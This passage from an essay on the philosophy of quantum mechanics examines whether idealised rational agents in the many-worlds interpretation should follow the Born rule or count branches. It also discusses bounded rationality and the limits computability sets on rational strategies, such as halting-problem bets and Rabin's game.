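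The approximation test offers a better defence, at least of the Born rule itself. In the example, an agent who follows the rule can lose at most $2\times10^{-9}$ by making the wrong arbitrary choice, so it hardly matters how she settles the disputed cases. For someone who counts branches, an arbitrary choice can change the value of a bet from 0.5 to 0.99. Both strategies need arbitrary choices, but Kent is wrong to treat those choices as equally serious. His objection to the *proof* is stronger, because the agent in the proof needs a complete ranking before she has any utilities and before she knows that weights matter, so she cannot yet dismiss the disputed cases as trivial.

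### Other idealised agents

Philosophers and economists also argue about idealised agents for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics. The usual ideal agent is logically omniscient, meaning that she believes every logical consequence of her beliefs. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak showed how far real thinkers are from this ideal. Testing a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table requires a line for every combination of true and false, so 138 independent beliefs require $2^{138}$ lines, or about $3.5\times10^{41}$. Cherniak calculated that a computer could not check them all in 20 billion years, even if it checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. There are better methods than truth tables, but any set of beliefs has infinitely many consequences, and no finite agent can draw them all. Cherniak therefore kept the limits on time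 and memory that the usual ideal removes, and required a rational agent to make only some of the appropriate inferences.

The economist Herbert Simon had already kept those limits, and limits on information, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He wanted a theory for agents with the knowledge and computing capacity that real organisms have. Someone selling a house, for example, can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it, without working out the best time to sell. Simon considered this a rational way to choose, and he thought economic theory was wrong to model agents as able to calculate everything.

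Julia Staffel, in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), keeps the demanding ideal but asks why people who will never reach it should try to get closer. Part of her answer is that getting closer brings them more of the benefits that make the ideal worth having. Suppose a woman is 70 per cent confident that it will rain and 50 per cent confident that it will not. She will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if it rains and 50 cents for one worth \$1 if it doesn't, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. If she lowers her confidence to 65 and 40 per cent, she is still incoherent but loses only 5 cents. This partly supports the approximation test, because it explains why closeness to an ideal matters. It also suggests that the test should require the agent to gain something by getting closer.

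Jennifer Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), defends theories that abstract away from all human cognitive limits. Her ideal thinker has limited evidence but responds to it perfectly. Carr worries that if we build some of our limits into the standard, the choice of which ones will depend on context and convention. For instance, a person might be rational given her memory, but not given her memory on a good day. David Thorstad replies in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?* (2024), drawing on theories of bounded rationality from cognitive science. On his approach, the limits that matter depend on the agent's actual abilities and the time and effort it takes to use them, which are facts about her rather than conventions.

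Wallace does not fit neatly into any of these positions, because he removes different limits at different points. His theorem assumes that the agent knows the quantum state of her branch. He calls this assumption unrealistic but convenient, and says it would be enough for her to know the weights of the possible results. But when he defends his axioms, he keeps some of her limits, including the effort it would take to list her options. An agent who can know the state of her whole branch could presumably list her options too, even if there were many.

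### Where to draw the line

Wallace's phrase "physically realisable" suggests that we should keep the limits that physics imposes on the agent and remove the rest. The agent's precision would then remain limited. But physics also prevents any finite brain or computer from being logically omniscient. We would have to keep that limit too, which would put the perfectly consistent ranking in the ordering axiom in doubt.

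The approximation test appears to do better, because we ask what happens as a limit is gradually relaxed. With more time, an agent can remove more of her inconsistencies, and with better instruments she can follow the Born rule more closely. She may not always know how close she is, but that problem also affects approximations to some uncomputable ideals. However, the test leaves open which limits may be relaxed. If agents could gain ever more information of every kind, the trader would pass too, since the more he knew about tomorrow's prices, the closer he would come to buying only winners. To exclude the adviser's rule, we must hold the trader's ignorance of the future fixed, yet learning the weights more precisely is also a way of gaining information. Physicists have methods for estimating weights, while nobody has a method for reading tomorrow's prices today. That is a good practical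 reason to treat the two cases differently, but it depends on which methods people have and how much precision they need, and an agent whose utilities span $10^{30}$ needs so much that she is not much better off than the trader.

Kent thinks that anyone who calls a strategy impractical should specify how much computation a rational agent can do, and then check whether that limit separates the Born rule from its rivals. Wallace sets no such limit, so Carr's worry about convention applies to him as well.

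If there is no definite number of branches, branch counting fails however far we idealise the agent. If there is one, an agent who could track every microscopic event might be able to carry out the strategy, and Wallace would have to explain why we may remove an agent's ignorance of the weights but not her ignorance of those events. It would not be enough to repeat that weights are easier to know, because the numbers in Kent's simulated universes were also easy to know, and that gave nobody a reason to bet by them.

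## Can the many-worlds argument do without the requirement?

Wallace thought branching indifference had a better defence than the realisability requirement. In *Three kinds of branching universe*, he asks readers who still doubt the requirement to be patient, because quantum mechanics allows a "much more powerful defence" that does not rest on practical limits. This defence is that there is no number of branches for anyone to care about. If so, an agent with perfect instruments and unlimited memory would have no more reason to count her successors than anyone else would.

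### Why there might be no number of branches

To count her successors, an agent has to divide the quantum state into parts and count the parts that are not empty. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, Wallace gives several reasons why physics does not settle how to do this, all of which are left out of the usual tree diagrams with two or three lines at each fork. Realistic models of large objects have infinitely many dimensions, which rules out a finite list of separate successors. The states that decoherence picks out usually form a continuous range, like positions along a line. Branches also separate continuously instead of splitting at particular moments.

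One can still count successors by dividing the continuous range into cells, but the count depends on arbitrary choices. Smaller cells interfere with one another more, and the theory doesn't fix how much interference is too much. Wallace imagines someone who decides that an overlap of $10^{-10^{10}}$ between branches is too much, and adjusts the cells to reduce it by a tenth. Written as a decimal, the original figure has about ten billion zeros before its first nonzero digit, so no experiment could detect the adjustment. Yet it could change the number of successors dramatically. Rotating the whole set of cells by $10^{-10^{10}}$ degrees could do the same, and would leave decoherence intact.

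Wallace claims that the number of successors does not have even an approximate value. Many ordinary quantities are only slightly vague. Two people counting the trees in a wood may disagree about whether saplings count, but their totals will be similar. The number of successors is more like the length of a coastline, which keeps growing as one measures with shorter rulers, because a shorter ruler follows smaller inlets, so someone who wanted to own as much coastline as possible would have to say which ruler to use.

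Wallace holds that a large-scale pattern is real if it helps to predict or explain what happens, even if its boundaries are inexact. The weights of ordinary outcomes do this, and they hardly change when one redraws the cells. The number of successors changes greatly when the cells are redrawn, and it explains nothing about how the quantum state evolves. Greaves also holds that decoherence leaves this number undefined. Saunders explains that it once seemed definite because, before decoherence theory, physicists defined branching by experiments with a fixed list of possible results, so there appeared to be one branch for each result.

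### Weighted and emergent universes

In his unpublished paper, Wallace compares quantum mechanics with simpler universes that also branch. In a *weighted* branching universe, the branches form a tree with definite forks, and each branch has a numerical weight. When a branch divides, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one. An agent in such a universe has a definite number of successors. If she wants as many as possible, she wants something real, and Wallace would need the realisability requirement, or something like it, to criticise her.

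It is also unclear why an agent in such a universe should bet according to the weights. Wallace imagines a "weight detector" with a dial that shows the weight of the agent's branch. The reading has no effect on her health, her money or anything else she values, and each of her successors will be indifferent to it. The people in Kent's simulated universes are in much the same position, since they can read a number written into their world but have no reason to care about it.

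Wallace's third kind of universe is an *emergent* branching universe, where the basic physics does not describe a tree. The tree is an approximate, large-scale description, which can be made finer until it stops being useful. Wallace argues that quantum mechanics describes a universe of this kind. A description that is too coarse puts a live cat and a dead one in the same branch, while one that is too fine gives branches that interfere and no longer behave like separate worlds. Many acceptable descriptions lie in between, but none is the finest, and the range has no sharp limits.

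Wallace concludes that the number of successors is "just meaningless". It also follows that no successor has a weight of her own. Suppose the up result has weight 2/3, while the up result together with a flicker of the laboratory lamp has weight 1/50. A successor who sees "up" and notices the flicker fits both descriptions, and countless finer ones, so the dial has no single number to show. Kent's example therefore does not carry over directly to quantum mechanics. This removes a reason to dismiss the weights, but it does not provide a positive reason to bet by them, which the theorem is meant to do.

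The new argument for branching indifference has two premises:

1. The number of an agent's successors is an artefact of how one describes the physical world, and not a feature of that world.
2. A rational agent cares only about features of the physical world.

Wallace therefore concludes that a rational agent does not care about branching that leaves every reward unchanged. Neither premise is about what anyone can do. If both are true, Wallace can drop the requirement from his defence of this axiom. The only other axiom that depends on the requirement is continuity, and the proof does not use continuity for ordinary bets with finitely many rewards.

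*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) opposes the whole programme, but it calls the absence of a definite number of branches the central point of Wallace's case. It gives little weight to the practical argument, arguing that the strategies people can pursue have no bearing on whether branching affects probabilities. It also suggests that an agent might be able to increase branching after all, by increasing the rate of entropy production.

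That suggestion exposes a gap in the new argument. Premise 1 is about the *number* of branches, but the conclusion is about any preference for more branching. People can measure and affect entropy, so if branching increased with entropy, an agent could aim at more branching without counting branches. Wallace might reply that such an agent really cares about entropy, and that her utilities can reflect this because her successors find entropy within their branches. But this will not satisfy someone who cares about entropy only because she thinks it brings more successors.

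### Many branches, but no number of them?

Critics have found it hard to see how there can be many branches if there is no number of them. In *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics*, Saunders, who is sympathetic to Everett, calls this a worry in its own right.

Dizadji-Bahmani's *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse* distinguishes two readings of Wallace's claim. The number of branches might be indeterminate, meaning there is no fact about what it is, or indeterminable, meaning there is a fact but nobody can find it out. He argues that neither claim is justified. He considers branch counting the natural rule for an Everettian because every branch is equally real.

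Wallace can do without the realisability requirement only if there is no fact about how many branches there are. If the number exists but nobody can find it, someone who counts branches is in the same position as the trader who wants to buy shares that will rise, and Wallace needs the requirement again. His reasons do support the claim that there is no fact, since no further measurement would tell anyone which cells to use. But they come from idealised models, and the infinitely many dimensions might belong to the models and not to the world. The arbitrary choice of cells is harder to dismiss in this way, because it would remain in a model with finitely many dimensions.

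Wilson accepts that the number is indeterminate but denies that indifference follows. If no claim about the number of branches is ever true, there is no true answer to how many people exist across all branches, which Wilson thinks comes close to reducing the theory to absurdity. He prefers to treat the number as we treat baldness. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are definitely bald, and a man can definitely prefer not to be. Similarly, the number of branches can be definitely greater than one. If an agent values copies of herself, a future that definitely contains more copies is definitely better, even if there is no fact about how many more.

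The logic is sound, but it helps the agent only if one of her acts definitely produces more branches than another. Every sensible division of the quantum state must rank the two acts in the same way, just as every sensible way of drawing the line counts a man with no hair as bald. Wallace's random-number generator, which shows one of a million numbers whenever a coin lands heads, looks like a promising example. If one uses the same cells for both acts, switching on the generator seems to add branches.

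Saunders gives a reason to doubt even this. In a standard model of a particle in a gas, a state confined to a small region has some amplitude everywhere an instant later. Every cell then contains a little of the state, so the number of non-empty cells is the same whatever anyone does. The generator can increase the count only if one ignores cells of very small amplitude. This requires an arbitrary threshold, and it already treats low-weight branches as less important than others.

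Wilson agrees that branching indifference is hard to dispute if it is meaningless to talk about the number of branches. But he points out that it is then unclear how the theorem applies to real choices, since the bets in the proof have a definite number of branches. Wallace answers this in *The Emergent Multiverse* by showing that one can change the coarse-graining without changing whether an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. The model can therefore use a definite number of branches, because it doesn't matter which number one chooses.

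One can also accept that the number of branches is indefinite without holding that the world itself is. Glick and Le Bihan (2024), in *Metaphysical indeterminacy in Everettian quantum mechanics*, review arguments for that stronger view, including one based on the number of branches. They conclude that these arguments need metaphysical assumptions beyond Everettian quantum mechanics.

### Khawaja's rule

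In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja gives the most detailed recent defence of branch counting. He uses it to challenge Everettians rather than to help them bet. He argues that if Everett was right, agents would have at least as much reason to count branches as to follow the Born rule, which would leave Everettians unable to explain the probabilities that physicists observe.

Earlier rules averaged over the final branches or divided the probability equally at each split. Under Khawaja's rule, an agent who observes a result should at that moment give equal credence (degree of belief) to every branch consistent with her evidence, so her credences depend on when she looks. Two cases illustrate this. In both, a device measures the spin of one particle, and measures a second particle only if the first result is up.

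- **Double Observation.** The agent closes her eyes for the first measurement and opens them before the second. When she looks, there is one up branch and one down branch. Her credence that the first result is up should be 1/2.
- **Delayed Observation.** The agent keeps her eyes closed until both measurements are over. There are now two branches in which the first result was up and one in which it was down. Her credence that the first result was up should be 2/3.

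A rule that divides probability at each split gives 1/2 in both cases. Khawaja admits that this rule may look more natural, but he thinks that is because we are used to chances that have nothing to do with observers. His agent is unsure which branch she is in, and he sees no reason why her credence should not depend on when she finds out.

His main argument for the rule is that it makes her successors' beliefs as accurate as possible. Suppose she gives credence $c$ to "the first result was up" in Delayed Observation. A standard measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, squares the distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Two of her successors are in up branches and one is in a down branch, so their total inaccuracy about this claim is

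$$2(1-c)^2+c^2 .$$

This is 0.75 if $c$ is 1/2 and about 0.67 if $c$ is 2/3, which is the lowest possible total.

The sum treats all three successors equally, though, and an Everettian may object that they have different weights. If each spin measurement has equal amplitudes, the two up branches have weight 1/4 each and the down branch has weight 1/2. The weighted total is then $\tfrac12(1-c)^2+\tfrac12c^2$, which is lowest when $c$ is 1/2. Khawaja recognises that the argument depends on whether we weight the successors. He argues that a low-weight successor feels pain just as sharply as a high-weight one, and that anyone who weights their interests must be willing to inflict agony on millions of low-weight successors for the sake of a few high-weight ones. Greaves accepts, more or less as a basic principle, that we should care about successors in proportion to their weight. Khawaja considers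 this far too extreme to accept without an explanation.

He also argues from exchangeability, the principle that reordering a set of events should not change their joint probability if the frequencies stay the same. Three observers can occupy three branches in six ways. Any one observer is in a given branch in two of the six, so if all six are equally likely, her probability of being there is 1/3. But this assumes much of what is in dispute, because an Everettian who thinks that weight matters will not agree that the six arrangements are equally likely when the branches have different weights.

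The dependence on timing becomes more awkward when money is involved. Khawaja suggests that for rewards other than accuracy, the agent should count branches when she receives and uses up the reward. Suppose a bet pays 100 if the first result is up and −80 if it is down. If she receives and uses the payoff before the second measurement, the bet is worth 100 × 1/2 − 80 × 1/2 = 10. If she has to wait until after it, the bet is worth 100 × 2/3 − 80 × 1/3 = 40. She should therefore be willing to pay for a delay, even if none of her successors minds when the money comes. This conflicts with diachronic consistency. Khawaja would say that an agent need not follow such principles when she already knows how many successors will get each result, but this reply again assumes that each successor should count equally.

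### Can a vague number guide anyone?

Khawaja denies that vagueness makes branch counting impossible. He compares branch counting with the principle that credences should match objective chances. Some chances may be vague too. For instance, the chances in statistical mechanics arguably depend on the assumption that the universe began with low entropy, and "low" is vague. Nobody concludes that we should stop using those chances as guides.

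Khawaja suggests two ways an agent could use branch counts when the number of branches is vague. If acceptable definitions of a branch give a range of ratios, she could adopt an imprecise credence that covers the whole range. Or she could treat a claim about what she should believe as true only if it is true on every acceptable definition. Khawaja argues that on every such definition, the ratio depends on how the measuring device responds to each spin, not on the amplitudes. If so, she should not follow the Born rule in general, even if no exact credence is right.

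How much this guides the agent depends on how wide the range is. Suppose the bet from before pays 100 on up and −80 on down, and acceptable definitions put the share of up branches between 0.45 and 0.55. The bet is then worth between 1 and 19, so the agent should accept it. But if the share could be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, as in the earlier example of redrawn cells, the bet is worth between −78.2 and 98.2, and she can't use her credence to decide whether to accept it. The chances in statistical mechanics are useful guides because they are only slightly vague. Wallace's examples suggest that branch number is enormously vague, unless there is some principled way to exclude lopsided divisions.

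If the range is that wide, branch counting is no longer a practical alternative to the Born rule. But this does not quite establish branching indifference, because an agent may have an imprecise credence without being indifferent, just as someone who cannot compare two careers need not consider them equally good. To rule out a preference that doesn't guide action, Wallace would need either his claim that the number of branches is unreal or some principle that rational preferences should guide action. Such a principle would bring back something close to the realisability requirement.

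### Attempts to make the count precise

Saunders thinks that branch counting has failed because people have counted wrongly. In *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics*, he argues that a good rule should depend on the quantum state and should change only slightly when the state does. The old rule fails this test. If electrons are prepared ever closer to spin up, and a device produces ten up branches and ten down branches whenever both amplitudes are above zero, the old rule gives down a probability of 1/2 every time. Yet in one series Saunders uses, the weight of down falls from 0.75 for the first electron to about 0.022 for the tenth and about 0.00024 for the hundredth. The old rule's probability would drop to 0 only for an electron prepared exactly spin up, and Saunders points out that no real preparation is exact.

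Saunders takes his alternative from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who in the 1870s wanted to count the microscopic states of a gas. There are infinitely many, because the particles' possible positions and velocities form a continuum, so Boltzmann divided the continuum into cells of equal volume and counted those. The number of cells in a region depends on their size, but the ratio between the numbers in two regions does not, apart from rounding errors that vanish as the cells shrink. Saunders counts branches the same way, using cells of equal amplitude. If up has weight 2/3 and down has weight 1/3, cells of weight 1/300 give 200 up branches and 100 down branches, and cells of weight 1/3,000 give 2,000 and 1,000. The ratio is two to one in both cases, as the Born rule requires.

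This would also help with branching indifference. If the up branch splits in two, each half has 100 of the original 200 cells, so the total is unchanged. An agent who counted as Saunders does would have no reason to want the split.

Khawaja thinks this is the right strategy for Everettians but doubts that it works. He argues that decoherence already provides branches, because a branch is a part of the quantum state that hardly interferes with the others. The number of branches depends on the device and its surroundings. Saunders uses a different criterion when he groups parts of the state into cells of equal amplitude, so he is either adding something to the theory or changing what "branch" means. Khawaja also sees no reason why a rule for setting credences has to be continuous. A function that equals 1 for states of definite energy and 0 for all others jumps when the state changes slightly,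 and nobody thinks it threatens quantum mechanics.

*Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) similarly objects that Saunders's rule does not follow from the core postulates of quantum mechanics or from his own idea that probabilities are frequencies. It proposes instead that one should be indifferent only between things that are equally real in a physical sense. Branches differ in "thickness", the proportion of the quantum state they occupy, so one should not treat a thick branch and a thin one alike.

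Khawaja's criticism shows that Saunders's cells are not the only possible branches, but not that they are unacceptable. If small cells do not interfere with one another, neither do larger cells made by grouping them, so a division into equal amplitudes can be as free of interference as any other. This also weakens Khawaja's claim that branch counting conflicts with the Born rule on *every* acceptable definition of a branch. He would have to exclude Saunders's division, and requiring that branches not interfere does not seem enough to exclude it. But if many divisions are acceptable, Saunders needs a reason why agents should count by his. The best reason he gives is continuity, which may not persuade someone who accepts sudden jumps in credence.

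Barrett and Goldbring (2021), in *Everettian mechanics with hyperfinitely many worlds*, address the problem of counting infinitely many worlds. At a conference in 1962, the physicist Boris Podolsky remarked that Everett's theory seemed to involve a "non-denumerable infinity of worlds", and Everett agreed. Ordinary counting doesn't help there, because half of an infinite set can be as large as the whole. Barrett and Goldbring use nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematics that adds infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the usual ones. A *hyperfinite* set has $N$ members, where $N$ may be infinitely large, but it obeys many of the same rules as a finite set. For example, if one divides a line into $N$ equal intervals and $N$ is infinitely large, the fraction of them in the left-hand third is 1/3, up to an infinitely small error.

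Infinity alone therefore does not prevent us from comparing numbers of branches. The choice of cells is still open, though, and dividing the left-hand third more finely than the rest would give a different ratio. The model also does not favour branch counting, because Barrett and Goldbring stipulate that the probability of each world is its squared amplitude, which may be infinitely small. They note that Wallace excludes infinitely small probabilities to prove his theorem.

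### Uncertainty about one's own outcome

Wallace had another defence of branching indifference, which does not depend on whether there is a definite number of branches. In the 2003 version of *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, he again relies on Saunders's view that someone about to branch should be uncertain which successor she will become.

Suppose she is sure to have a reward of utility $u$, and an extra measurement would split her branch into many, each with the same reward. Whatever probabilities $p_k$ she gives to these branches, they add up to 1, so her expected utility after the measurement is

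$$\sum_k p_k\,u=u .$$

She should therefore be indifferent to the measurement. The proof does not assume the Born rule, since any probabilities would give the same answer. For the same reason, it does not by itself rule out branch counting. Someone who calculates her $p_k$ by counting final branches also satisfies branching indifference, and Wallace needs diachronic consistency to rule her out.

An agent who knows the whole quantum state still seems to have nothing to be uncertain about. Saunders and Wallace later tried to make sense of such uncertainty through an interpretation of ordinary talk about the future. *Branching with Uncertain Semantics*, by Belnap and Müller, examines that proposal. According to Wilson, Wallace eventually decided that probability does not require uncertainty. If so, he can no longer use uncertainty to support branching indifference.

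One could avoid the problem by having the agent close her eyes until the branching is over, as in Khawaja's cases. She is then in one branch but does not know which. But she has to choose her bets before the measurement, when she is not yet in any of the later branches, so it is not obvious that her later ignorance should affect them.

Even if the agent is uncertain which successor she will become, she may care about the others. A parent who will go to live with one of several children can still want them all to be happy. The calculation above covers only what the agent expects for herself. If she wants as many happy successors as possible for *their* sake, she could accept the calculation and still want more branching.

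### Other branches as possibilities

Wilson's own proposal, which he calls "indexicalism", deals with both problems by combining four assumptions. First, branches run in parallel from the beginning, exactly alike until they diverge, rather than sharing a past. Second, each branch is a complete possible world. Third, a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow" corresponds to the set of worlds where it rains tomorrow. Fourth, "actual" works like "here", in that each person uses it to refer to her own world.

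On this picture, an agent lives in exactly one world even before a measurement. She can know everything about the quantum state without knowing which of many matching worlds is hers, so she can be uncertain about the result in a fairly ordinary way. The probability of rain is the weight of the set of worlds where it rains.

Extra branching adds more worlds to a set without changing which set her own world belongs to. If she is going to receive a reward, the extra worlds are only more ways in which she might have received it. Wilson thinks she should care whether the reward is actual, not how many other ways there were to get it. He can also answer his own example in which God offers to copy the solar system. The copies would be part of the actual world, so we may have a reason to want them. The people in other branches are merely possible, and he thinks we should care only about what is actual.

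This seems to settle the matter by changing a word. The inhabitants of other branches think, feel and suffer exactly as we do, and the theory does not make them any less real. Someone who worried about them may still worry after learning that Wilson calls them merely possible. Wilson's answer follows the philosopher David Lewis, who held that all possible worlds are as real as ours. Lewis accepted that his view was incompatible with an ethics that seeks to maximise the good of everyone, wherever they are, but he thought that philosophers had invented this ethics and that people do not really live by it.

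Wilson argues that the physics does not settle which metaphysical picture is right, and that Everettians may choose his because it makes sense of probability and supports branching indifference. This is reasonable for someone who is already convinced that Everett was right and wants the most coherent version of his view. It is less convincing as an answer to critics, who see the trouble with probability as evidence against the theory. They can say that Wilson chose his metaphysics to remove that evidence.

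### Ignoring changes in the surroundings

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Sebens and Carroll start from a principle about belief rather than axioms about preferences. Their agent has already branched but has not yet seen the result. According to the principle, her credence that she is any particular one of several observers with identical experiences should not depend on the state of their environment.

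Branch counting violates this. Suppose a device measures an electron's spin, and measures a second electron only if the first result is up. After the first measurement there are two branches, so an agent who counts branches has a credence of 1/2 in down. After the second there are three, and her credence in down falls to 1/3, even though nothing has happened to her or to the first electron and she has learned nothing new.

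The principle also leads to the Born rule. The derivation starts by comparing two states in which the up and down branches have equal amplitudes. In the first state, a lamp glows red in the up branch and green in the down branch. In the second, the colours are swapped.

1. In the first state, up and red go together, so the agent's credence in up equals her credence in red.
2. Because the amplitudes are equal, one can get from the first state to the second by swapping up and down on the electron and its detector. As far as the lamp is concerned, this is a change in the surroundings, so her credence in red stays the same.
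3. In the second state, red goes with down, so her credence in red equals her credence in down.
4. One can also get from the first state to the second by swapping the colours of the lamp. As far as the electron is concerned, this too is a change in the surroundings, so her credence in down is the same in both states.

Her credences in up and down must therefore be equal in the first state. With unequal amplitudes, the two swaps would lead to different states and the argument would fail. But if up has weight 2/3 and down 1/3, something in the surroundings can split the up branch into two of weight 1/3 each. The principle ensures that this split does not affect her credence in up. All three branches now have equal weight, so her credence in up is 2/3.

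The split serves the same purpose here as the extra split in Wallace's proof that an agent should be indifferent between games C and D. Wallace needs branching indifference to show that the agent does not mind the extra split, while Sebens and Carroll need their principle to show that the split does not change what she should believe. Sebens and Carroll's argument does not depend on what an agent could carry out, and it applies even in simplified cases where the number of branches is definite.

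Dizadji-Bahmani replies that branch counting is far more intuitive than the principle, so we should give up the principle when the two conflict. He also argues that Sebens and Carroll are inconsistent because they treat equivalent mathematical expressions as the same physical situation in a crucial step, while their framework requires that such expressions sometimes describe different situations. His appeal to intuition is not very strong, since the thought that a distant device should not change one's credence about a measurement that is already over is just as natural as treating equally real branches alike.

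Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, raises a more technical problem. Sebens and Carroll hold that a measurement makes the whole universe branch, including observers far away. Gao considers Bob and another such observer, who share a pair of entangled particles. He argues that after the split, Bob's local state in each branch no longer contains the amplitudes, so Bob lacks the information he needs to calculate the Born rule probabilities. If Gao is right, the problem lies in how Sebens and Carroll describe branching, and a version of the principle might survive with a more local account.

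The table sets out what each route assumes in place of the realisability requirement.

| Route | What it assumes | What critics dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No number of branches (Wallace) | The number is an artefact of description, and rational agents care only about physical features | "More than one" may still be definite, and a vague number may still guide credences |
| Cells of equal amplitude (Saunders) | Agents should count branches by dividing the quantum state into parts of equal amplitude | Decoherence does not single out this division |
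| Uncertainty about one's own outcome (Wallace) | Someone who knows the whole quantum state can still be unsure which successor she will become | There seems to be nothing left for her to be unsure about |
| Other branches as possibilities (Wilson) | Other branches are not actual, and agents should care only about what is actual | Their inhabitants are as real as we are |
| Changes in the surroundings (*Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*) | Credence about one's own location does not depend on the state of the environment | Branch counting may be more intuitive, and global branching may lose the amplitudes |

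## Can a rational strategy be one that no computer could follow?

Disputes about branching often raise the question of whether there is anything for the agent to count. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can work out, provides cases where this question doesn't arise. In these cases, the right choice is a definite mathematical fact and the agent has all the relevant information, but no computer could find the right choice every time.

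An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a computer can follow mechanically. A function is computable if some algorithm gives its correct value for every input after finitely many steps. The usual model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has a finite program but as much time and memory as it needs. It is a highly idealised agent, since it never makes mistakes and can run for longer than the age of the universe. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild recommends computability as a middle ground between the unlimited agents of standard decision theory and agents who are short of time and memory. The restriction is mild, because people, animals and existing software are most likely computable agents.

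### Betting on whether a program halts

The halting problem is to tell, for any program and input, whether the program eventually halts or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it, and Poonen (2012) sketches the proof in *Undecidable problems*. Programs can be numbered, so one program can take another's number as its input. Suppose an algorithm could solve the halting problem. We could use it to write a program H that, given a number x, halts if program x runs forever on input x, and runs forever if program x halts on input x. Given its own number, H would halt if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

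For each program, an agent chooses between two bets. One pays \$1 if the program halts, and the other pays \$1 if it never does. The agent can read the whole program, and somebody who knows the answer pays out. If she took the winning bet every time, anyone could solve the halting problem by watching her choices. No computer can solve that problem, so none can pick the winning bet every time.

Any computer can take either bet, though. Poonen points out that for a single question there is always an algorithm that gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which algorithm it is. Here that algorithm is either "choose *halts*" or "choose *never*". A list of a million answers would likewise cover a million programs, but no computer can follow a rule that gives the right answer for every program.

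The trader cannot follow his adviser's rule either, but that is because he lacks information about tomorrow. The agent here has the program in front of her, so it is harder to dismiss her rule as depending on facts outside her perspective.

A logically omniscient agent would win every bet on whether a program halts. If a program halts, one can prove it by running the program, so she would believe that it halts. If she noticed that she did not believe a program halts, she could conclude that it runs forever, provided her beliefs were true. No computer can tell for every program whether it halts, so no computer can be logically omniscient, however much time and memory it has.

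A computer can still get each answer right eventually. It outputs "never" while it runs the program, and changes that answer at most once, if the program stops. But no time limit is long enough for every program, and the computer often can't determine whether it has run a program for long enough. Perfect betting therefore fails the strict approximation test, which requires a single level of precision good enough for every decision. It passes the looser version, because for each bet some amount of time is enough to reach the right choice.

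If idealised agents must be computers, the realisability requirement rules out "always take the winning bet" as a rational strategy. If they need not be, we could give the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given ordinary program halts. Turing's argument then applies again, because no computer with this oracle can determine which of the programs that *use* the oracle will halt. We could add a stronger oracle, but it would have the same problem. Someone who allows uncomputable strategies has to say which oracles an idealised agent may have, or else give up the idea that an agent's abilities limit what rationality can demand.

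### Rabin's game

Settling the halting bets requires somebody who knows the answers. In 1957, the computer scientist Michael Rabin described a game that two people can finish and score themselves. The game uses a program that lists a set $S$ of whole numbers as $g(0), g(1), g(2)$ and so on.

1. Player 1 names a number $i$.
2. Player 2, who has heard $i$, names a number $j$.
3. Player 1, who has heard $j$, names a number $k$.

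Player 1 wins if $g(k)=i+j$, meaning that the total $i+j$ is on the list and he names its position. Otherwise player 2 wins, so she wants a total that is not on the list. If infinitely many numbers are missing from $S$, some of them are larger than $i$, so she always has a winning reply.

Rabin made $S$ a *simple set*, a kind of set that the logician Emil Post discovered in 1944. A program can list all of $S$, and infinitely many numbers are missing from it, but no program can list an infinite set made up only of missing numbers. To construct such a set, one can number all the programs that list numbers, run them side by side, and put into $S$ the first number greater than $n^2$ that program $n$ produces. Any program that lists infinitely many numbers eventually produces one that goes into $S$. Yet $S$ leaves out most numbers. Only programs 0 to 999 can contribute a number up to a million,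 so $S$ contains at most 1,000 of the numbers in that range.

Suppose a computer could work out a winning reply $f(i)$ to every $i$. Then $i+f(i)$ would always be missing from $S$. The computer could list these totals by running through $i=0,1,2,\ldots$, and infinitely many of them would be different, because each is at least as large as its $i$. But no program can list infinitely many numbers missing from $S$. So no computer can carry out a winning strategy for player 2, although one exists.

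Suppes (1958), reviewing Rabin's paper, adds that if player 2 uses the same computable strategy in every game, player 1 can learn how to beat it after finitely many games. He can try different opening numbers, write down her replies, and keep listing the members of $S$ until one of the totals appears. He then knows which $i$ to open with and which $k$ to finish with.

How much this matters to player 2 depends on the set. With the one just constructed, she will very probably win if she chooses at random. If player 1 names 5 and she picks $j$ at random from 0 to 999,999, at most 1,001 of the possible totals are in $S$, so her chance of losing is at most about 0.1 per cent. A wider range makes this chance as small as she likes, so a computer with a source of random numbers can get as close as it likes to a certain win, although no computer can play perfectly. But some other simple sets leave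 out so few numbers that a random guess would almost always lose.

Player 2 could play perfectly with a halting oracle, because she could ask it whether the listing program will ever produce a given total. Some other games require a more powerful oracle. Blass (1972) studied games in which the players go on naming numbers indefinitely, and showed that if the rules are computable, there is always a winning strategy somewhere in the hyperarithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how powerful an oracle they need. But these strategies can lie arbitrarily high in the hierarchy, so no single oracle within it is enough for all these games.

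### Preferences a computer can act on

Some economists have adopted a version of the realisability requirement. Richter and Wong, in *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, put it as "I can't use a preference that I can't compute". Much of economic theory still holds under this requirement.

In *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand*, Richter and Wong (1996) consider a consumer who chooses between bundles of goods. A program can generate each quantity to any number of decimal places. The consumer's preference is computable if a program, given any two bundles, eventually outputs "yes" when she strictly prefers the first and never outputs "yes" otherwise. If her strict preferences are consistent in the usual way, they are computable exactly when a computable utility function represents them.

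But a computer generally cannot recognise indifference. Suppose the consumer always wants more milk, and a program compares the amounts in two jugs by calculating them ever more precisely. The program will eventually detect any difference, but if the amounts are equal it will run forever, because a difference could still appear at the next step.

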